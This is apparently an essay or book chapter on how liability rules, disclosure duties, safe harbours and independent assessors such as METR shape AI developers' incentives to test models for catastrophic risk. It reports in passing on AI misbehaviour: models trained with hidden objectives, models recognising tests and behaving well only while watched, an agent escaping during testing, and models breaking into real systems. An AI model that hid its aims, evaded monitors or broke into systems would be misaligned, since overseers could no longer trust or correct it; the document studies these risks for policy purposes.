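*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) begins with the case in which everyone knows the risks. An accident would cause a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% if the person who might cause it takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with great care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. Someone who never pays for accidents will take no care, whereas someone who is strictly liable will choose moderate care.

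An AI developer often has to spend money to find out how likely its system is to cause harm. Shavell studied this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), and Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Under strict liability, people learn as much about the risk as they should and then take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, especially on whether courts judge only the precautions people took or also their decision whether to find out about the risk.

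### Three rules applied to one model

Suppose a developer has finished a model and believes there is a 4% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it will cause $2 billion of harm to outsiders unless the developer adds a $100 million safeguard, which would prevent all of the harm. A $20 million test would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous.

Without the test, the expected harm is 4% of $2 billion, or $80 million. The safeguard costs $100 million, so it doesn't seem worth buying. With the test, the developer spends $20 million and buys the safeguard only if the model turns out to be dangerous. The expected total cost is 20 + 0.04 × 100 = $24 million, so testing saves society $56 million on average. Whether the developer tests depends on how much of the $80 million it would have to pay.

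| Rule | Expected cost to the developer with no test and no safeguard | With a safeguard but no test | With a test, and a safeguard if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $80 million | $100 million | $24 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer actually knew | $0 | $100 million | $24 million |
| Negligence with a duty to investigate | $80 million | $100 million | $24 million |

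Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm, so it tests.

If courts apply negligence and consider only what the developer actually knew, the developer can avoid liability by not testing. Without a test, it knows only that there is a 4% chance of danger, which does not justify a $100 million safeguard, so it is not negligent and owes nothing. If it tested and found the danger, it would have to buy the safeguard or risk paying $2 billion. Testing would therefore cost the developer $24 million on average, while not testing costs it nothing. So it does not test, and outsiders bear the expected $80 million of harm.

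A duty to investigate removes this advantage. Skipping a worthwhile test is now careless, so a developer that skips one must pay for the harm the test would have allowed it to prevent. The expected cost of not testing goes back up to $80 million, so the developer tests.

Judging developers by their actual knowledge discourages testing only in some cases. If the chance of danger were 6%, the expected harm would be $120 million and the safeguard would be worth buying even without a test. A developer that did nothing would be negligent on the facts it already had. It could buy the safeguard for $100 million or test first at an expected cost of $26 million, so it would test. With these figures, a developer gains by staying ignorant only when the chance of danger is between about 1% and 5%, where the test is worthwhile but the untested safeguard is not. Many catastrophic risks from AI are plausibly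 of this kind, too unlikely to justify an expensive precaution without a test but serious enough to justify testing.

### What a court has to know

A court applying strict liability needs to know how much harm occurred and what caused it. A court enforcing a duty to investigate must also decide whether a test was worth running. That requires some idea of whether a suitable test existed, what it would have cost, how likely the danger seemed beforehand, how reliably the test would have revealed the danger, and what the developer could then have done about it.

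Rough answers will often be enough. A perfect test in this example would be worth buying at any price below $76 million, because it cuts the other expected costs from $80 million to $4 million, so the court doesn't need to decide whether the test would have cost $20 million or $40 million. The test doesn't have to be perfect either. If a $20 million test caught only half of dangerous models, the expected total, including the test, would be $62 million, still less than the $80 million expected without it. The test would be worth running even if it caught only slightly more than a quarter of them.

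The probability of harm is harder for a court to establish. A developer would win if it persuaded the court that the danger had seemed only half a percent likely, because the expected harm would have been $10 million and the test would have cost $20 million. A court that wrongly accepts such low estimates will again reward developers for staying ignorant.

Courts also cannot enforce a duty to run a test they have never heard of. If an engineer at the company devises a better test and publishes nothing about it, the victim may not know the test exists, let alone that the developer skipped it. Strict liability, as Choi accepts, gives the developer a reason to use such superior knowledge.

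The difference is even greater if no test exists yet. A strictly liable developer would pay up to $76 million for a perfect test, so it would spend up to $38 million on research with an even chance of producing one. A developer under a duty to investigate owes nothing for failing to run a test that nobody has invented. It might even prefer that nobody invent one, because it would have to pay for the test once it existed. Strict liability can encourage research into dangers that are unknowable today, as the judges in *Beshada* hoped.

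Negligence can also encourage too much testing, as Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that this happens because people who meet the standard of care escape liability. Suppose the safeguard would leave $500 million of the harm and the test costs $65 million. Testing would bring society's expected cost to 65 + 0.04 × (100 + 500) = $89 million, compared with $80 million without it. But if courts judge precautions by how dangerous the model really was, the developer would expect to pay $80 million if it doesn't test and only $69 million if it does, because once it has bought the safeguard it owes nothing for the remaining harm. It would therefore choose to test. For catastrophic risks, too much testing seems less worrying than too little, although it can also delay useful releases.

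One advantage of negligence trials is that customers and competitors can learn from the evidence, because the court has to examine how a developer behaved to decide whether it was careful. In a strict liability case, the parties may have no reason to argue about the developer's care.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to test under all of these rules. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a company that learns about a risk may discover that it faces unusually high costs, so a cautious company might prefer to stay ignorant and buy insurance at a known price. They show that when insurance is available, information can have a negative value to the company under both strict liability and negligence. That is unlikely where a test saves as much as it does here. A more ordinary danger is that an insurer charges the same premium whether or not the developer tests, which removes most of the saving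 from testing.

### Why manufacturers avoid research

The calculation for strict liability assumes that victims can prove what harmed them. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, shows that victims of toxic chemicals often cannot. No toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and Wagner partly blames tort law. People who develop cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific evidence that it can cause their disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it finds a danger, the results would help people sue the company. A manufacturer that does no research can usually expect that nobody else will do it either.

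Even exemplary testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer, because courts may still hold the manufacturer liable for the dangers it finds. Wagner concludes that the manufacturer's rational choice is to remain ignorant of those dangers.

The developer in the AI example may also choose not to test, even under strict liability. If victims of an untested model had a one in five chance of proving that it caused their losses, the developer's expected cost without a test would fall from $80 million to $16 million, which is less than the $24 million it would spend on testing and any safeguard. It tests only if victims would recover at least 30% of the harm on average, whether the shortfall comes from missing evidence or the developer's inability to pay. The same threshold applies under a duty to investigate, because the developer again compares the cost of testing with the damages it expects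 to pay.

How far this argument applies to AI depends on the harm. Wagner notes that it may not apply when an injury appears immediately after exposure, or is so distinctive that it can be traced to one substance. A cyberattack by an AI agent often fits this exception, because the damage is quick and computer logs may record it. Proving that a chatbot gradually worsened a user's mental illness is more like proving that a chemical caused cancer. An engineered epidemic falls between the two, because victims would have to prove that the model's help made a difference. The developer's tests of how much the model helps novices could be the best evidence that it did, which gives the developer a reason not to run them.

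Wagner also separates ignorance that companies could prevent from questions that science cannot yet answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million at the doses people receive, researchers would have to keep six million rodents for up to two years. It makes no sense to punish a manufacturer for omitting that experiment, but much more sense to punish one for omitting a routine study. In AI, failing to test whether a model could help someone grow a virus is like omitting the routine study, while failing to predict the power grid blackout is more like omitting the rodent experiment.

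Lin, in *Deciphering the chemical soup*, calls the failure to test chemicals a rational response to markets and existing regulation as well as to liability rules. Having a regulator may not solve the problem. In *Medical Device Dangers* (2026), Horvath describes how makers of medical devices also choose ignorance, even though the US Food and Drug Administration regulates the devices. Patients, doctors and juries then make decisions with less information than they could have had. Horvath doubts that the obvious remedies, such as giving the agency more power to require clinical trials, are likely to succeed.

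### Making the failure to investigate the wrong

If the need to prove causation protects an ignorant manufacturer, the law could drop that requirement. Margaret Berger, a law professor, proposed this in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). Claimants in toxic injury cases normally have to prove that the substance can cause their kind of illness. Berger would instead hold a company liable for failing to develop and share important information about the risk. A company that had done the necessary research and published it would not be liable under this rule.

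This would greatly change the incentive to test. The developer in the example could no longer hope that a lack of evidence would defeat its victims' claims, because those claims would rest on its failure to do the research that could have produced the evidence. A court would need to determine what research a responsible company would have done, but not what that research would have found.

The objection is that a company might pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose a developer skips a biological evaluation, and an epidemic begins a month later with no sign that anyone used its model. Making the developer compensate every victim would be absurd, but if the rule requires proof that the model contributed, much of the old problem returns. Bernstein makes a similar criticism of a later proposal by Berger and Aaron Twerski, which would let patients recover for losing the chance to make an informed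 choice about a drug, even if they could not prove that it injured them. Berger and Twerski drew on litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that claimants blamed for birth defects. Bernstein argues that under their criteria a manufacturer could be liable even if no sound scientific evidence had ever shown that its drug caused the harm. Their proposal would also do little for bystanders in an AI disaster, who never had a choice about using the model.

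Penalizing developers for failing to test would avoid some of this difficulty. The developer in the example saves $24 million by not testing, so a penalty slightly above that would be enough to make it test if it were sure to be caught. If the authorities catch only one such omission in four, the penalty has to exceed $96 million. Both figures are far below $2 billion, and the authorities could collect the penalty before anyone was hurt. They would need to know which tests to expect, but they would not have to reconstruct how a disaster happened.

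Courts could also order the research. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor, proposed a "knowledge remedy" that would oblige defendants to conduct studies relevant to the claims against them. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) lists her premises, including that claimants cannot afford these studies and that manufacturers do not do them, or not in good faith. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, builds on the idea and wants liability rules to make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. Lin would compel chemical testing through public nuisance, the doctrine California now relies on against OpenAI.

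A court order to investigate is more useful while a model is still in use than after a single catastrophe, because the results can prevent further harm. The company doing the study would also be the one with the most to lose from it, so the court would have to specify the methods or have someone else check the work.

### The effect of a duty to publish

Requiring developers to publish whatever their tests find can discourage testing, as *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows. In its model, each company sells a product whose risk it does not know but can pay to discover. A company that is allowed to stay silent will publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell whether the company is hiding a bad result or never tested. If the company must publish everything, it loses sales when a result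 is bad, so testing is worth less to it and fewer companies test.

Suppose a company would earn $110 million after publishing a good test result and $30 million after publishing a bad one, and considers the two equally likely. If it must disclose any result, testing gives it expected earnings of $70 million, which is $10 million more than the $60 million it would earn without testing. If it may stay silent, customers might suspect it of hiding a bad result, which could reduce a silent company's earnings to $55 million whether or not it has tested. Testing would then lead to either $110 million or $55 million, an average of $82.5 million, which is $27.5 million more than it would earn without testing. The company would therefore pay for a $20 million test only if it could hide a bad result.

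Mandatory disclosure is still better for customers once the company has the information. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that either policy can be better overall, depending on whether the extra good news that companies discover and publish is worth more than the bad news they conceal. The same holds under negligence, because companies in the model take due care, so customers bear any remaining harm. Under strict liability, a disclosure requirement makes no difference. Customers don't need to know the risk because they know they will be fully compensated, and the company includes the cost of that risk in the price.

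The model fits catastrophic AI imperfectly because it is about customers who might be hurt by what they buy, whereas most victims of an epidemic or a blackout would be bystanders. Customers may not stop buying an AI system because it endangers strangers, so publishing a bad result might reduce the developer's sales less than the model predicts. It could hurt the developer more in other ways, since it may attract regulators and lawsuits. The result for strict liability also depends on full compensation and on customers being unable to reduce the harm themselves. A hospital that knows an agent sometimes deletes records can keep better backups, which protect it better than a promise of damages would.

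The advantage of voluntary disclosure in the model comes from good news that companies would not otherwise have discovered. But when the danger is catastrophic, outsiders most need the bad news, which a company would keep to itself.

Polinsky and Shavell also argue that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should require them to disclose the results, because disclosure could then no longer discourage testing. But they note that regulators seldom know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a particular flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would probably have similar gaps, which would matter more as models gained new abilities. Even so, a developer that has to run the listed tests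 cannot avoid bad news by skipping them, so a duty to publish those results does much less harm than a duty to publish whatever the developer happens to discover.

### Whether the developer or the user should pay

Some AI accidents happen because a developer released an unreliable system and a user trusted it without checking. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses whether the developer or the user should pay for the harm. Its model covers hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), not catastrophes.

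In the model, an expert such as a surgeon must choose between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a patient. The expert can ask an AI system for advice and can also pay to check whether the advice rests on sound information. Advice based on sound information is always right and other advice is right half the time, so a system with sound information 80% of the time is right 90% of the time. The developer can spend money to make sound information more likely, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

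If the expert must pay for the harm, the expert has the right incentives to choose between the two courses and to check the advice, but the developer has too little reason to improve the system. If the developer must pay, it invests in accuracy, but the expert checks less and may even use the AI partly to pass on the liability. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable is best only when the expert's checks are critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to work without them, the developer should be liable.

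They find, surprisingly, that an improvement in the underlying technology can make things worse by leading experts to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Better human checking can also lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. Making the developer liable can reduce the use of AI, because an expert who expects to check carelessly, and whose reputation would suffer from a mistake, may decide not to use the system.

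The argument for making developers pay for ordinary mistakes depends on users being unable to see how much a developer has invested in safety. De Chiara and colleagues contrast their model with earlier work by Hay and Spier, in which users can see how much a manufacturer has spent on safety. If those users can also afford to pay for the harm, making them liable is enough, because they will demand safer products. Reliable public information about an AI system's tests would bring AI closer to that case and so weaken the argument for developer liability for ordinary mistakes.

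The concern that users will take less care if the developer pays for the harm would not much weaken the argument for developer liability in cases of catastrophic misuse. A terrorist who asks a model for help will not check its advice to protect the public, and fear of damages is unlikely to deter somebody planning mass murder. When an agent escapes during the developer's own testing, there is no outside user. Shared responsibility makes more sense when a business gives an agent access to its systems and could have limited what the agent could do. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays unless the user failed in a duty to supervise. This rule preserves more of the developer's incentive to test and the user's incentive to supervise, but it requires a court to determine whether the user actually checked.

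### Effects on innovation

A liability rule that led to more testing could still be a mistake if it stopped companies from developing useful products. Evidence from older industries suggests that moderate liability can encourage innovation but very heavy liability can suppress it.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared research spending relative to sales and the number of new products introduced across American manufacturing firms with different expected liability costs. Higher liability costs went with more product innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products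 to make them safer. However, a comparison between firms cannot entirely separate cause from effect, because firms with novel products may also attract more lawsuits.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses a sudden change in liability to study innovation in medical implants. Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants with a Teflon coating, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of the implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. Litigation over silicone breast implants grew at about the same time, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of implant materials did not fall significantly.

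This is good evidence that liability can damage an industry other than the one that pays. An AI developer might refuse to supply a start-up that makes medical software, for example. But patent counts don't measure benefits to patients, and some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's. A frontier developer also differs from DuPont, which sold a general-purpose material and had not designed the implant that failed. The developer designs the system that may be dangerous, usually earns a good deal from it, and can often monitor how customers use it. If fear of liability makes it refuse to let an untested agent run a virology laboratory, preventing that use may be well worth the lost innovation.

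## What outside assessment does, and whether it should protect a developer

A developer cannot run some tests itself, however strong its incentive. It may lack the necessary skill or secret information, or be too close to its own work to judge it. It then needs outside assessment, meaning testing or review by someone independent. A developer that pays for such a review and opens its records to the reviewer will want to know whether a good result protects it in court.

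### Why outsiders may see more

Only scientists with security clearance could recognise that a model had solved a foreign weapons programme's problem, and they are not allowed to tell a private company why an answer is dangerous. They can still tell it what to look for. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models and gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers could use without learning the secrets behind them. The two announced in 2025 that they had used the list to build a filter for worrying conversations.

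A developer can buy ordinary expertise. Anthropic's outside evaluators include the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture, and METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's July incident. Anthropic could hire its own virologists instead, but it cannot examine what happens inside its competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment of the AI agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If two companies each dismiss an odd incident as a fluke, an assessor that has seen both incidents may notice a pattern, though its confidentiality agreements may limit what it can tell either company.

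An outside assessor also loses nothing if a release is delayed, and has not spent months building the safeguards it is judging. Insiders can overlook their own failures for a long time. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material.

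Preparing for an outside assessment can itself reveal a problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and reported three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR had not yet examined anything, but without its request the fourth case might have stayed hidden.

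### From access to report

An outside assessor first has to negotiate access with the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic let it use the model for ten business days and read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own, but its conclusions rested mainly on what Anthropic had told it. An assessor that relies on the developer's information can spot weak arguments but would struggle to detect false or missing facts.

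*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how much an assessor's access to a model matters. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but a court would have good reason to ask what access an assessor had.

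The assessor then needs a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and by which route, because this determines what it will look for. Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. No one tests for a danger that is missing from the list, so an assessor that only checks the developer's reasoning about the listed dangers may miss the same ones the developer missed. The millions of agents that unexpectedly shut down a power grid could pass such an assessment if the developer had not listed that danger.

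The threat model also affects when to test. In a progress report to its funders, METR (2026) argues that periodically reviewing a whole company is much more promising for addressing misalignment than checking a single model when it is released publicly. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because it happened inside a company's testing programme and involved an unreleased model.

Tests are better at finding abilities than at ruling them out. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it or because the tester prompted it badly. If the model succeeds at every task, the tests don't show where its abilities end. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully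 automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. The model in the previous chapter's example had a 4% chance of being dangerous. If a test that never raises a false alarm catches 70% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.2%. If the test catches only 20%, the chance falls only to about 3.2%. For misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), nobody has a reliable figure for the catch rate. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and this was the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

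Finally, the assessor writes a report, and the developer usually has some control over what the public can read. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text. A reader therefore needs to know who could change the report as well as who wrote it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from the models it had in July. It rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

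Anthropic claims in the contents pages of its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If it is wrong about that, it thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It admits that its models may be better at covert action, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

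METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR says it made only minor changes after the company's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

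Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. A misaligned model is dangerous only if it can carry out a harmful plan without being stopped, so an assessor can be fairly relaxed about a weak model even without knowing much about its aims. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and the limits of a model's abilities are hard to establish, as METR had found in June.

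The reviewers judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. These are criticisms of the evidence, and the reviewers could make them while agreeing with the report about the level of risk. If a method would probably return "low" whether the true risk was low or moderate, its result is a poor reason to believe either.

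The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the episode's best argument for outside assessment, because an expert who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic and could not have known it.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access like that of employees, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious people or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

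The first results show a drawback of deeper access. In November, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It was better informed than in October, but the public had to take more of its reasoning on trust.

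SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges is plainly right about authority, since METR cannot stop a release. The October review is some evidence that METR is not too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. But when a developer can veto publication, outsiders see only the reviews it allowed. Anthropic itself proposed in June that the law should leave evaluators largely free to publish their concerns.

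### What an assessment proves in court

A developer that had commissioned an outside assessment would use it as evidence of due care. If only outsiders could have found the danger, this evidence should count for a lot, because the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* requires consulting them. A jury would still want to know what the developer asked. A company that gave a weapons laboratory two months and complete access has a much better defence than one that gave a friendly consultant two days. The developer must also have acted on what the assessors told it.

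Suppose a model of the kind METR reviewed goes on to cause a disaster through misalignment that the company's tests missed. The company could point out that independent experts had agreed the risk was low. The victims could reply that the same experts had told the company that its evidence was inadequate and its monitoring weaker than it looked. Both would be right, and much would depend on what the company did between the review and the disaster.

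The victims' reply is strong because an assessor's warning gives the developer notice. The victims then need only produce the report, rather than prove that a reasonable developer would have discovered the weakness. If the company ignored the warning, they may be able to ask for punitive damages. A published warning also gives notice to competitors.

A developer worried about liability has a reason not to commission an assessment, because the findings could put it on notice of a danger. Or it might have its lawyers hire the assessor, hoping to keep the report confidential as legal advice. American courts do not always accept this. After hackers stole customers' data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the security firm Mandiant investigated for the bank's lawyers. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have needed a similar one even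 without a lawsuit. An AI developer that assesses its models before every release would find it hard to argue that those assessments were mainly legal advice.

If the law treats an unfavourable report as proof that a developer knew of a risk, but gives little credit for a favourable one, some developers will prefer not to be assessed. Supporters of a safe harbour want to correct this imbalance with a rule that protects developers from some liability if they meet stated conditions.

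### California's experiment with a safe harbour

California considered a generous safe harbour in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the March version, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified at the time. The protection also covered businesses and individuals using the model, and excluded only intentional misconduct.

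Supporters saw the bill as a way to get safety standards that could keep up with the technology. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised it for managing risk through voluntary cooperation without heavy-handed regulation, but urged caution about who would do the certifying. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

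The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff added that this protection would discourage businesses from examining certified products, since their findings might later be evidence that they had caused the harm on purpose. The protection, though meant to reward investigation, could therefore reward ignorance, like a negligence rule based only on what a developer actually knew.

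They also feared a race to the bottom, in which certifiers compete for customers by lowering their standards. In the previous chapter's example, a proper assessment, with a safeguard if the model needs one, costs the developer $24 million on average. Suppose a lax certifier charges $5 million and never finds anything. If its certificate gives complete protection from liability, the developer saves $19 million by choosing it, and outsiders bear the full expected harm of $80 million. Without the safe harbour, a strictly liable developer would have paid for the proper assessment.

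McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant produced contrary evidence. In the example, the developer would still choose the lax certifier if victims could overcome this presumption less than about 24% of the time.

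This presumption might have changed little in practice. Anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption that contrary evidence can overcome mostly restates that burden. The presumption would matter more if jurors took the certificate as an official endorsement, or if judges required unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

The legislature then removed the protection entirely. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of the June 2026 version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no presumption of care and describes a state commission that would set standards for auditors. The legislature also removed the commission before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

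The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to work out how it will recognise expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

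So the result in California is close to ordinary negligence law. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued from the start that courts could already consider whether a company had met a good standard. The new law may still be useful, because it could create recognised auditors and standards for courts to consider. But it defines an AI audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a company can comply with every law and still have a model that would help someone start an epidemic.

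### Whether a better safe harbour would work

The March bill was a crude version of the idea, and a legislature could write a narrower one that protects a developer only against claims about dangers the assessor had properly examined. The developer would lose the protection if it withheld relevant information, ignored a serious finding or substantially changed the model afterwards. Shielding the developer only from punitive damages might also be enough, and would leave victims' compensation unchanged. Under such a rule, inviting criticism would not leave a developer worse off.

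With these conditions attached, a safe harbour would save less work than it is supposed to. A court would have to decide whether the assessor had looked properly and whether the developer had told it everything, which are much the same questions as in a negligence trial. If the law required only a simple certificate, courts could check it easily, but it would also be easy to abuse.

A safe harbour also gives developers a reason to be open only if they expect to pay damages without it. If victims can rarely prove their case, even complete protection is worth less to the developer in the example than the $24 million it would spend to qualify. A legislature that offers a safe harbour while victims still struggle to prove causation may attract only developers that can qualify cheaply.

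The argument for protecting a developer is strongest when nobody could assess a danger without the developer's cooperation. If a government laboratory needs a company's unreleased model to study a weapons risk, and the company could lawfully refuse, the public gains from an agreement. Even then, protecting the company from claims about what the laboratory missed would leave the victims of an epidemic to bear the loss. A narrower protection would cover only the fact that the company cooperated, so that nobody could use its request for help as an admission of danger, and would harm victims much less.

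### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Unusually good evidence supports the worry about lax certifiers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and measured the pollution themselves to check the auditors' figures (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

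Under the existing system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a different system, in which each factory was randomly assigned an auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated among the worst polluters.

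Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution and that their incentives made the difference. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show exactly how much each change contributed.

California's new law addresses only part of this problem. A recognised auditor must manage conflicts of interest and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please it. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 without pay, which removed the fee but not its dependence on the developer for access. Assigning assessors at random from a qualified list and paying them from a common fund would address both problems more directly, though frontier AI may have too few qualified assessors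 for the choice to be very random. Anthropic has itself suggested government or pooled funding.

The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. An inspector can check a reading by putting a second probe in the chimney, but nobody has an independent measure of a model's true aims. A supervisor could partly replace repeated measurements by giving assessors models that it had deliberately trained to have hidden aims, as in the experiment with four teams, and paying more to the assessors who found them. This would show which assessors can detect the kinds of misalignment that people know how to create, but it might show less about their ability to detect the kinds that arise by accident.

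### The assessor's own liability

Another way to make assessors careful is to let victims sue them. The best-known European test of this involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which hundreds of thousands of women around the world received. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system for years before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand.

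PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued the certifier. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because the certifier had no evidence of a problem.

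French women did better in 2021, when an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making, so anyone who compared its purchasing records with its production would have discovered the fraud. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done its job properly and had itself been deceived. Courts in two countries reached opposite results about the same certifier because they disagreed about how suspicious it should have been.

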